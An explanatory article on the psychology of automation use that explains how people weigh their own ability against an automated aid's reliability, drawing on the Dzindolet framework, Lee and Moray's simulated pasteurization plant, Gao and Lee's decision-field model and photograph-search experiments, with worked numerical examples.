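# Perceived utility of automated aids: how people weigh their own ability against a machine's reliability when deciding whether to delegate

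## What perceived utility means and how the comparison is supposed to work

In the psychology of automation, perceived utility is how much better or worse a person believes a machine would do a task than they would do it themselves. People make this comparison when they can choose between the two. A plant operator, for example, can run a pump by hand or switch on its controller, and a soldier can search a photograph for a hidden figure or accept a detection program's verdict. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) set out the idea in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, to explain two opposite failings reported in earlier research. People rely on machines when they should not, and they ignore machines that would have done better than they did. The researchers proposed that the choice depends on two beliefs, one about the machine and one about oneself,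 and that people can be wrong about both. "Utility" is narrower here than in economics, because effort and stakes enter the framework separately.

### The basic terms

An automated aid is a device or program that can do a task, or advise on it, in place of or alongside a person. Delegation means using the aid's output instead of one's own, for a whole task or for a single item. Reliability is the proportion of cases in which the aid is right. The same measure applies to a person working alone, so the two can be compared. This measure treats all mistakes as equally bad. That suits an experiment in which the researchers tell participants that missing a soldier is exactly as bad as seeing one who is not there. It is a poor measure for a smoke alarm, because missing a fire is worse than sounding a false alarm.

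Trust is a person's belief that the aid will perform well, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Self-confidence is a person's belief that they can do the task well without the aid. Neither is a behaviour. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something people do. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See define trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition includes feelings and views about the designers' intentions, whereas only expected accuracy matters for perceived utility.

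The terms misuse, for overreliance on automation, and disuse, for neglecting or underusing it, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See's review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which put the expected benefits at risk.

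Dzindolet and colleagues judge over- and under-reliance against a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid only when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is relying on an aid when not relying on it would give a better result, and disuse is not relying on it when relying on it would give a better result. By this standard, whether someone should rely on an aid depends on their own accuracy as well as the aid's. Someone who is right 60% of the time commits disuse by ignoring an aid that is right 70% of the time, but a colleague who is right 80% of the time is sensible to ignore the same aid.

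Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their own ability, or an aid's, match the actual ability. Lee and See apply the term only to the machine. They plot trust against the machine's capability, with overtrust (leading to misuse) above the diagonal and distrust (leading to disuse) below it. Their chart has no axis for the operator's own skill, but a person whose trust matches the machine's capability can still turn down an aid that is better than she is because she overestimates herself.

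### Why trust in the aid cannot predict its use

Most theories available in 2001 dealt with trust in the machine. Muir, one of the first researchers on the subject, drew on research into trust between people and argued that operators will trust automation if it is predictable and dependable and if they have faith that it will handle situations they have not yet met. In their 1998 model, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman defined trust as the perceived probability that the system is reliable in a given situation.

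Dzindolet and colleagues raised an objection that applies to both accounts, so they did not take sides. A predicted reliability is meaningful only when compared with a standard of performance, and the obvious standard for someone who could do the job by hand is their own performance. Suppose two operators both believe that an aid is right 85% of the time. One thinks she would be right 90% of the time on her own, and the other thinks he would be right 75% of the time. She should keep the task and he should delegate it, but a questionnaire that measured only trust would not show this difference, because they trust the aid equally.

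They also had some evidence from Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators' use of the automatic controllers followed their estimates of the automation relative to their own ability. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise the result by saying that people whose confidence in doing a task exceeds their trust in the automation will often forgo the automation. There are many exceptions, and Lee and See likewise write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". But they count self-confidence as one of several things besides trust that can influence behaviour, along with workload and awareness of the situation, whereas in the 2001 framework it is half of the comparison.

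### From actual reliability to a decision

The framework starts with how reliable the aid is and how reliable the person is. People have no direct access to either, so they rely on estimates. Dzindolet and colleagues treat each estimate as depending on the actual ability and some error, and they name one likely source of error for each.

A bias toward automation affects how people judge the machine. Before they have any experience with it, they expect it to be nearly perfect. The evidence is a small experiment in which participants predicted how many errors an aid would make before they judged 200 photographs of terrain, some of which contained a camouflaged soldier. Half were told that they would first see the verdict of a "contrast detector", a program that looked for signs of a human figure, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's verdict. The instructions warned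 everyone that the aid was not perfect. On average, those told about the machine expected it to make 14.19 errors in 200 trials (about 93% correct), while those told about the previous participant expected 46.17 (about 77% correct).

The gap is large and shows that people expected a lot of the aid, but 93% is an overestimate only if the aid does worse than that. The finding also differs from that of a 1973 study, cited in the report itself, in which people began with negative expectations of automation.

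The bias toward automation distorts a person's estimate of how good a machine is. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka coined for using a machine's answer as a shortcut in place of one's own search for evidence. Automation bias can occur without any such estimate, because a person can adopt the answer on the screen without considering how good the machine is. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to take the same shortcut with answers from a human adviser.

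The report attributed people's errors in judging their own ability to the self-serving bias, the tendency to judge one's own ability or contribution too favourably. It argued by analogy from social psychology, where people exaggerate their share of a group's work and overestimate how much they can finish in a given time. The claim was still a hypothesis at this stage, because that evidence did not measure how well people know their own accuracy at a visual search.

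People then compare the aid's ability with their own. If they think the aid is more capable, its perceived utility is high and they will tend to use it. If they think it is less capable, its perceived utility is low and they will tend to do the task by hand. Accurate estimates lead to appropriate use, but overestimating the aid's utility can lead to misuse, and underestimating it can lead to disuse.

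A weakness of the framework is that final choices alone cannot test it. Thinking too well of the machine raises its perceived utility, while thinking too well of oneself lowers it, and the framework does not specify which bias is larger. Anyone who looks only at the final choice can therefore attribute any disuse to the self-serving bias and any misuse to the bias toward automation. Researchers can test the framework by asking people to estimate both their own performance and the machine's, then comparing those estimates with the actual scores.

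### The comparison as a subtraction

Dzindolet and colleagues drew the comparison as boxes and arrows and did not write an equation, although their abstract does speak of the "difference" between the reliability of the aid and that of manual operation. A fair paraphrase of the diagram is:

perceived utility = perceived reliability of the aid − perceived reliability of oneself

A positive result favours delegation and a negative one favours keeping the task.

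In an invented example, a person is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 88% of the time. The aid is right 90% of the time, but she believes it is right 85% of the time. Perceived utility is 85 − 88, or −3 percentage points, so she keeps the task. Over 100 items, she will make about 20 mistakes where the aid would have made about 10. Her reasoning was sound, since she chose the option she thought more accurate, but she overestimated herself by 8 points and underestimated the aid by 5. These errors add up to 13 points, enough to hide the aid's real advantage of 10. With only one of the errors, she would have delegated, because she would have compared the aid's 85% with her true 80%, or its true 90% with her inflated 88%.

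She underrates the aid, which is the reverse of the bias toward automation. This is plausible for someone who has worked with an aid for a while. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested perceived utility in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they underused the automated aids more. The researchers explained this by supposing that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, an initial expectation that machines are faultless. With that expectation, people's opinion of a machine can fall a long way when it makes mistakes.

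Opposite errors produce misuse. Suppose the same person, still right 80% of the time, believes she is right only 75% of the time. Her aid is right 70% of the time, but she believes it is right 93% of the time, about what the students expected of the contrast detector. Perceived utility is now +18 points, so she delegates and gets about 30 mistakes per 100 items instead of 20. Overestimating the aid would have been enough to make her delegate, even if she had judged her own accuracy correctly.

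Errors in judging one's own ability and the aid's reliability affect the decision only through the difference between them. A person who overrates herself and the aid by the same amount will still choose correctly. The larger the real gap between her and the aid, the harder it is to choose wrongly and the more a wrong choice harms performance. If the aid is 2 points better, a small misjudgement of the gap can reverse the decision, but little is lost. If the aid is 30 points better, she has to misjudge the gap by more than 30 points to choose wrongly. So if misjudged reliability were the only cause of bad delegation decisions, they would be common mainly where they do little harm. People who turn down an aid that is far better than they are must be badly mistaken about the gap or have some other reason.

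### When a better aid changes nothing

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that making an aid more reliable will not increase its use unless people come to see it as more reliable than manual operation. In the earlier example, the person believes she is right 88% of the time. If engineers improve the aid and her estimate of its reliability rises from 85% to 87%, she still works by hand. If her estimate rises to 89%, she switches to the aid. A theory based on trust alone would predict that each gain in perceived reliability brings some increase in use.

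The report used this threshold to explain mixed findings. Riley, and later Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, had found that people were more likely to over-rely on a more reliable system than on a less reliable one. But when participants in a photograph experiment worked with contrast detectors that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, they did not rely more on the more accurate ones. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people relied too much on an automated system both when it was consistently right 87.5% of the time and when it was consistently right 56.25% of the time. According to the framework, an aid's reliability makes no difference when all versions of the aid fall above, or all fall below, the person's estimate of their own ability.

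That is possible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the report gives no figures for what participants in those studies believed about their own accuracy. It is also less plausible for the flight simulation, where participants would have had to rate a system that was right 56.25% of the time above themselves. They were also performing two other tasks by hand, and people who only had to monitor did not over-rely on the system, so being busy may explain more of the over-reliance than a comparison of abilities does.

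Group averages are a poor test of the threshold because people differ in how good they think they are. As an aid improves, it will pass different people's self-estimates at different points, so the group's average rate of use will rise smoothly even if each person switches all at once. A gradual slope in group data is therefore consistent with the prediction, and a flat line is not enough to confirm it. A proper test would track individuals and record their estimates of both their own ability and the aid's reliability before each choice.

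### What else can decide the matter

The framework also includes influences other than perceived utility, two of which are social. People may keep a task because doing it themselves gives them a feeling of control, even an illusory one, and they may feel morally obliged to rely on themselves. One student, explaining why the reward should depend on his or her own answers, wrote that this seemed "more 'fair' to me". Effort matters too, because tiredness, boredom or a pile of other work makes doing the task manually more of a burden and the aid more attractive. Perceived utility can itself reduce effort, since people who think the aid is much better than they are may feel dispensable and stop trying.

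Responsibility may also belong on the list. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant. Some could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller. Others thought they could delegate it to another operator, who was actually the same automatic controller. Trust was more strongly related to delegation when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, their decision also depended on how they believed others saw them, and those who felt they came across as less trustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump. The researchers suggested that operators may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but carry all of it when the partner is a machine. Subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves out both this sense of responsibility and people's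 beliefs about how others see them.

Because of these other influences, a person may also knowingly choose the less reliable option, which is an intent error. In an appraisal error, by contrast, the person misjudges which option is more reliable, as in the invented case above. Telling people the true scores can correct an appraisal error but gives someone who makes an intent error no new information, so the two errors need different remedies.

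### Delegating a task, delegating an item, weighing advice

Experiments on perceived utility do not all study the same decision, and the comparison fits some of them better than others.

Perceived utility fits best when people delegate a whole task. In one procedure that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants judged about 200 photographs and saw the contrast detector's verdict on each only after recording their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their reward on ten randomly drawn trials. This choice was unusually clean because the work was already over, so neither option saved effort, and the detector's verdict could not have influenced their answer to the same photograph. A participant who wanted the larger reward only had to consider whose overall score was better.

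Average reliability can mislead when people can delegate single items. Suppose a person is right on 98% of easy items and 62% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that she averages 80%. Her aid is right 78% of the time on both kinds. She should keep the task if she must delegate everything or nothing, but if she can delegate item by item, she should hand over only the hard items, which raises combined accuracy to 88%. To do that, she has to recognise a hard item when she meets one. Lee and See describe a related property of trust in automation, temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. To delegate well item by item, people need to be similarly sensitive to changes in their own ability.

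Weighing advice fits this comparison least well. In another photograph experiment, the detector's verdict appeared first, and participants then took as long as they liked to give their own answer. Here the person always makes the final decision, and the aid's output is one piece of evidence among others. An aid that is less reliable than its user can still be worth consulting on items the user is unsure about. The order of events also mattered in Dzindolet and colleagues' photograph experiments, where disuse prevailed when the verdict came last and misuse when it came first. People who see the machine's answer before settling on their own may adopt it without comparing the machine's reliability with theirs.

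## Running a simulated pasteurization plant by hand or by automatic control

A plant operator chooses between manual and automatic control many times a day, and may know more about the controller each time. Muir proposed that trust governs this choice, so operators use the controllers they trust and take over from the ones they distrust. Muir also proposed that trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly while the controller runs without mistakes. Muir and Moray tested the proposal on a simulated plant in 1996. They found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it, and operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

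Muir had also argued that trust develops in stages, based first on how predictably the machine performs and last on faith in it. In the 1996 experiments, faith came first. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See had already argued that the order depends on what information operators have. For example, someone who has read what a controller is for but has never seen it run has little basis for trust except faith.

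All of this concerns the operator's opinion of the machine. Lee and Moray added her opinion of herself.

### Three days at the controls

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray asked participants to run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems. Participants could run each one by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could easily switch between the two. Subsystems occasionally failed under either kind of control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the tasks by hand.

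In Pasteurizer II, a later version of the simulation, operators set the feedstock pump rate, the steam pump rate and the heater, and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. The plant responded to adjustments with a delay, as real plants do. Comparing operator and machine in a task like this means judging how well each can keep the plant running, since there are no right or wrong answers to count.

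The doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with the plant. The first tracked operators' trust as faults appeared and disappeared. The second and third tested whether trust and self-confidence together could predict which controllers operators used. In the fourth, Lee recorded what operators looked at and found that they monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. Distrust can therefore take up an operator's attention even if she leaves the controller switched on.

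### How trust fell and recovered

In the 1992 article, Lee and Moray used a regression to identify what changed trust and a time-series analysis to describe how each change spread over time. Trust depended on how well the plant was performing and how large the fault was. It also depended on the recent values of both, and on recent trust. In words, the equation amounts to:

trust now = part of earlier trust + effect of current and recent performance − effect of current and recent faults + chance variation

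The first term makes trust slow to change. Later researchers took a value of about one half from this work for the share of trust that carries over from one step to the next. At that value, if a fault lowered an operator's trust by 20 points and then vanished, trust would still be down 10 points at the next step and 5 at the one after. Trust therefore recovers exponentially, fast at first and then more slowly. Muir correctly predicted that trust would rise slowly, but it also fell gradually. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

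Trust in the automation that controlled a pump did not fully recover after its reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see what the automation would have done, so they could not find out that it was working again.

A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and Moray also checked whether their ratings of trust and self-confidence were measuring the same thing, such as a general mood about the plant. They found that operators' trust in a particular controller varied independently of their self-confidence. This matters for any theory that subtracts one rating from the other, because the difference would provide very little information if the two always rose and fell together.

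Operators' trust in a controller depends on how predictable its faults are, as well as how often it fails. Muir and Moray, and later Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always runs too slowly by the same amount. Riley likewise found that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. So a single figure for a machine's reliability leaves out whether operators can allow for its mistakes, which they reasonably care about.

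### Predicting the use of automatic control

For the second experiment, Lee built a time-series model of how much operators used each automatic controller. It had three ingredients, and a fair paraphrase is:

use of automatic control now = part of earlier use + effect of (trust − self-confidence) + the operator's own leaning + chance variation

The leaning is a constant for each operator, positive for someone who uses automatic control more than her ratings would suggest and negative for someone who uses it less. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, and a third experiment gave similar results with different faults.

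These figures are high for research on human choices, but they describe the whole equation. Earlier use and personal leanings may account for much of them, and we can't tell from the overall percentage how much the difference between trust and self-confidence contributes. For example, an operator who leaves the heater on automatic all day is easy to predict from what she did an hour ago, whatever she thinks of the heater. The experiments do establish that the difference between trust and self-confidence corresponded to how operators allocated control, and that a model containing it worked under more than one pattern of faults.

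Operators tended to use automatic control completely when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control completely when their trust was lower. They seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. An S-shaped curve, the logit function, fitted this pattern better than a straight line. The curve is steep where trust and self-confidence are close and nearly flat where they differ greatly, so a small change in either has the most effect on an operator who is nearly undecided.

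The doctoral dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* relates these results to a wider pattern. A small body of research suggests that when people switch automation on and off themselves, their decision to use it depends on the combination of trust and self-confidence, not on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty. Accuracy and difficulty do matter when the automation is always present.

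### Operators who kept to one mode

Two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people compare their own ability with the machine's and pick the greater. Operators differed widely in how they liked to work, with some prone to manual control and others to automation. They were also unlikely to change a subsystem's mode during a session once they had set it, even after a failure.

The leanings could partly be a product of the questionnaire. Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that a rating of 7 means the same on both scales. If an operator tends to rate herself low and machines high, the subtraction will make her look keener on automation than she is, and the constant in the equation will correct for this. But Lee found in the third experiment that the leanings corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that measurement doesn't fully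 explain them. They can also come from experience. Riley found that students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to give tasks to automation. He attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation.

A small difference in trust can also grow. In Lee and See's account, two operators may begin with almost the same level of trust in the automatic controller, but only one switches it on. She sees it work and comes to trust it more. The other learns nothing new about it, and her trust may even decline. After a few hours their trust differs a great deal, and each operator's choice fits how her trust compares with her self-confidence. Ratings taken only at the end would predict use very well, although use had produced much of the difference in the ratings.

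Operators rarely switched modes, but this is evidence against the idea that they compare the two modes only if switching would have helped. In Dzindolet and colleagues' description of the experiments, the subsystem failed under both automatic and manual control. If a fault makes both modes worse by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, so an operator who compares them has no new reason to switch. In a later experiment with the same kind of plant, described below, each fault affected only one mode, and operators did switch. The design may therefore explain part of the reluctance to switch, but probably not all of it, because earlier use still mattered alongside trust and self-confidence in Lee's equation.

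Another possible reason is that switching takes effort. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that when it does, people will stay in whichever mode they started in, which can produce misuse in one person and disuse in another. This explanation is weaker here because participants could change modes easily. Some switches also weren't based on which mode would perform better, since operators sometimes deliberately accepted worse performance to learn how the plant behaved.

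A simple comparison rule therefore needs at least two additions to describe these operators. One is a personal starting point, so that two people with the same ratings can choose differently. The other is some resistance to change, so that a small shift in the comparison does not immediately reverse the choice.

### A model with memory and a threshold

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) built both additions into a mathematical model based on decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 to describe how people deliberate. In the theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between possible outcomes. Each thought pushes her preference a little towards one option or the other, and she decides once the preference passes a threshold.

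Gao and Lee illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Under automatic control, the operator gains 500 points if the fault is in manual control and loses 500 if it is in the automation. Under manual control, she gains 200 if the fault is in the automation and loses 200 if it is in manual control. Suppose she gives a share w of her attention to a possible fault in the automation and the rest to one in manual control, and values points at face value. Automatic control is then worth 500 − 1,000w to her and manual control 400w − 200, a difference of 700 − 1,400w. If she attends to both faults equally, the two options are worth the same. If she gives only 40% of her attention to a fault in the automation, automatic control is worth 140 points more. Because her attention shifts from moment to moment, so does this difference, and she can decide differently on two occasions without having learned anything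 new.

The original theory covers a single decision. Running a plant involves a series of them, and each affects what the operator sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs about capability, meaning how well the automation, or the operator, can do the job at present. If the operator can see how a mode is performing, she updates her belief about it as follows:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

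B is her belief, C is the actual capability, and n counts the time steps. The term in square brackets is her error, and b₁ sets how much of it she corrects at each step. With a perfectly clear display, b₁ is 1 and she corrects all of it. If b₁ is 10, she corrects a tenth.

If she cannot see how the mode is performing, her belief drifts back towards where it began:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n − 1)]

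A large b₀ makes this drift slow. Trust (T) and self-confidence (SC) then follow the two beliefs with a lag:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B for the automation + chance variation

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n − 1) + s × B for manual control + chance variation

If s is 1, trust equals the latest belief apart from chance variation. If s is 0.5, half of it comes from earlier trust. Finally, the operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

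P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

This is close to perceived utility, but it lags behind the operator's beliefs. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when P falls below −θ, and an operator working by hand switches back only when P rises above +θ, where θ is the threshold. Between those values, operators stay in their current mode. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore be in different modes because one was already using automatic control and the other was already working by hand.

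### A fault and a recovery, step by step

This example run uses invented capabilities. The automation's capability is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.1 during a fault, which lasts from trial 1 to trial 6. The operator's capability is 0.5 throughout, and she knows it, so her self-confidence stays at 0.5. She can see how well the automation is performing in either mode. The other settings, b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, are ones that Gao and Lee used. The run leaves out chance variation, and each step is one trial.

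| Trial | Automation's actual capability | Belief about it | Trust | Trust − self-confidence | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.40 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | automatic |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | automatic |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 | automatic |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.31 | manual |
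| 7 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.35 | manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.17 | manual |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.52 | +0.02 | manual |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.66 | +0.16 | manual |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.25 | manual |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | +0.32 | automatic |

The operator uses the broken controller for five trials and then works by hand for five trials in which the controller would have done better. Her trust is lowest in trial 7, after the fault has ended, because her information comes from the previous trial. In trials 4 and 5, her trust in the automation is already lower than her confidence in herself, but she leaves it on. Without the threshold, she would have switched to manual control in trial 4 and back to automatic in trial 9. If the fault had lasted only four trials, she would never have switched, and an observer would have concluded that the failure had made no difference to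 her.

The result changes a great deal if she can see the controller's performance only while she is using it. From trial 7 onwards she gets no new information, so her low belief in the controller recovers only by drifting back to its starting point. With b₀ at 50, the value Gao and Lee chose, she works by hand for about 90 trials before she tries the controller again.

Gao and Lee explain conflicting results by whether operators can observe automation they are not using. When automation carries out an action, such as driving a pump, an operator who takes over can no longer observe the automation, and in Lee and Moray's plant trust did not recover fully. When automation gathers information, as radar does in air traffic control, the operator can watch it even while ignoring it. Studies by Riley and by Parasuraman's group found that participants went back to automation immediately after it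 recovered. The explanation is plausible, although these studies also differed in other ways.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with data that Katrina See collected in 2002. Twenty-four people ran Pasteurizer II over three days, in four-minute trials. Every trial began in automatic control, and operators could switch at any time. There were no faults on the first day. On each of the next two days, operators ran six normal trials and then ten with faults. The faults affected either automatic or manual control and grew larger over the trials. Half the operators had the automatic faults first, and the other half had the manual faults first. Some heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard uninformative noise.

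Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. As automation faults grew, more of the simulated operators left automatic control, as the real ones had. The simulation also reproduced the S-shaped curve. When trust and self-confidence were equal, the curve fitted to the simulation gives about a 61% chance of automatic control, because the model includes a bias towards it. The chance rises to about 88% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3 and falls to about 25% when trust is 0.3 lower.

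Average trust ratings matched the simulated ones well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlations were above 0.8 except in one condition, where it was 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute much of that mismatch to one participant whose self-confidence dropped sharply when a fault began. Their chart of trust and self-confidence in another condition averages only six people, so a single unusual participant can change the average that much.

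Gao and Lee's checks on individual settings are more informative than the overall fit. In the condition with the informative sound and manual faults first, the chosen settings gave the 79% fit. Removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes while the real ones mostly spent a whole trial in one. Raising the threshold to about 0.7 reduced it to 4%, because the simulated operators never changed modes. But removing the lag, so that trust followed belief at once, still gave a fit of 77%. The operators' behaviour therefore strongly supports resistance to switching but gives very little support to slow-moving trust, which is supported mainly by the ratings.

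All these figures warrant caution because the model has five free settings, which Gao and Lee tuned partly by searching for values that fitted the same data. They also calculated capability entirely from the schedule of faults. A skilled operator and a clumsy one therefore have the same manual capability in the simulation, so the model cannot show what happens when people misjudge their own skill. Gao and Lee call for tests on other tasks.

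Later researchers have modelled trust and self-confidence in other ways. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue University master's thesis, treats both as hidden states that change with certain probabilities, and infers them from people's behaviour and self-ratings. Data from 340 participants again suggested that the combination of trust and self-confidence shapes decisions to rely on an autonomous system.

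### When an aid improves or deteriorates over 300 trials

Software may also get steadily better or worse, rather than having a fault that comes and goes. In two online experiments published in 2024, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested how such changes affect trust. Participants played a geologist who judged soil samples by colour. They saw an automated recommendation, then a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds, and said which colour was more common. The proportions were 51 to 49, so the task was hard. After 25 practice trials without the aid, they did 300 trials in six blocks of 50. Every ten trials they rated, from 0 to 100, their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability. They knew that the system's accuracy might vary from place to place, but nobody told them whether their answers or the system's were right.

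In the first experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. With the deteriorating aid, trust rose slightly during the first block, when the aid was perfectly reliable, and then declined after a delay. With the improving aid, trust declined steadily even as the aid approached 100% reliability, although the researchers had expected it to grow. In both groups, self-confidence rose above its initial level once the task was under way, with no reliable difference between the groups.

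Participants' accuracy changed with the aid's reliability. People with the improving aid got better at the task even as they reported trusting it less, so they presumably followed its recommendations on at least some trials. They may still have relied on it less as their trust fell. The experiment did not measure reliance directly, and because the aid's recommendations were more likely to be right, accuracy would have risen even if people followed them a little less often.

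The second experiment started the aid at 70% reliability for 49 new participants. Reliability reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust grew over the first four blocks and then levelled off, and self-confidence also grew. Accuracy moved between 80% and 85% without a clear trend, so the participants gained little from a perfect aid in the second half of the session. The researchers concluded that designers should not release an aid until it is about 70% reliable.

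That advice may be sensible, but the experiments give only weak support for the particular number. The 70% group took part in a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a starting level. That group also reported less trust in the first block than people whose aid performed at chance, which the higher reliability of their aid cannot explain. In earlier studies covered by Lee and See's review, the reliability below which trust fell quickly ranged from 60% to 90%, depending on the system. The more general finding has better support, since Fox and Boehm-Davis had also found that people who started with an unreliable system trusted it less, and were less willing to rely on it, after it improved.

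The steady decline is hard to reconcile with Gao and Lee's model. In their equations, an operator's trust moves towards an aid's actual capability when she can see how it performs, so her trust should not keep falling long after the aid has become better than she thinks it is. But these participants had no feedback and could see only whether the aid agreed with them. Suppose a participant would be right 75% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the aid's. An aid that guesses will agree with her on 50% of items. A perfect aid will agree with her on only 75%, because it will contradict her every time she is wrong. If she treats each disagreement as the aid's mistake, its reliability will appear to rise from 50% to 75% when it has really risen from 50% to 100%. If she expected more than 75% at the start, she could keep losing trust throughout.

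In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when participants had more confidence in themselves. The researchers suggest that confident people felt better able to judge the aid's performance. Kantowitz and colleagues had found something similar with drivers using a navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. People weigh their self-confidence against their trust in the machine, but self-confidence also seems to affect how they judge it. This helps operators whose confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident operator will blame the aid for disagreements caused by her own mistakes.

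## Choosing between one's own score and the machine's after 200 photographs

Lee and Moray could show that operators' choices followed a comparison between themselves and an automatic pump controller, but not whether the comparison was correct, because the two had no common score. Searching photographs for a soldier makes this easier to check. The soldier is either in the picture or not, so after a few hundred pictures, the person's errors can be counted and compared with the machine's. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) used such a search task to test perceived utility with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma.

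### The task and the choice that followed

The pictures showed terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in the same state. About half contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. Each picture stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. Students said whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence before seeing the contrast detector's answer. Some students had a human aid instead and saw the previous participant's answers.

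After the 200 photographs, the researchers told some students how many errors they and their aid had made. They then offered the students cafeteria coupons worth $0.50 for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each student had to choose whether her own decisions or the aid's would count, and then justify the choice in writing.

A student who had seen both totals didn't need to know how the detector worked or predict whether she would do better tomorrow, because the ten trials were drawn at random from the 200 already completed. If she had made 40 errors and the detector 20, she would have on average eight right answers in those ten trials and the detector nine. If people simply compare the two reliabilities and pick the higher, this is about the easiest decision they could face.

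### What students expected before they began

Before the task, students in one experiment predicted that the contrast detector would make 14.19 errors on 200 photographs and that the previous participant would make 46.17. The difference is 32 errors, or 16 percentage points of accuracy. At 50 cents for each correct decision, the students were in effect predicting that the detector's decisions would earn about 80 cents more than a fellow student's over ten trials.

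Perceived utility depends on how many errors the students expected to make themselves, but Dzindolet and colleagues do not report this. To prefer her own score to the detector's, a student would have needed to expect no more than about 14 errors on 200 photographs, each shown for less than a second. Some students may have been that confident. But the average student expected a peer to make more than three times as many errors, so most students probably expected the detector to make far fewer errors than they would.

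The researchers told the forecasting students that they would see the aid's answers before giving their own, whereas the students who later chose between two scores saw those answers afterwards. This is a limitation of the forecasts, though there is no obvious reason why the order would change how accurate a student expected the aid to be.

### Most students kept their own score

Among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose to earn coupons based on their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues take this figure from a manuscript they submitted to *Human Factors* in 1999, apparently the work the journal published in 2002. In a conference poster, Moes and colleagues (1999) reported 67% for college students who had learned that their aid made half as many errors as they did over 200 trials.

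These figures would be close to zero if every student had understood the totals, believed them and wanted the most coupons, and close to 50% if the students had not cared and had picked at random. They are well above 50%, so carelessness alone can't explain them. Most students seem to have wanted their own decisions to count, or at least to have treated their own score as the default.

The two results are not fully independent, because both came from the same small group of researchers. They also don't show how common the preference is. The students in the poster's study knew that the aid had halved their errors, while the 2001 report describes the detector in the 81% study only as "far superior". The lower figure might be due to a different gap between the students' performance and the machine's, or to a different way of presenting that gap.

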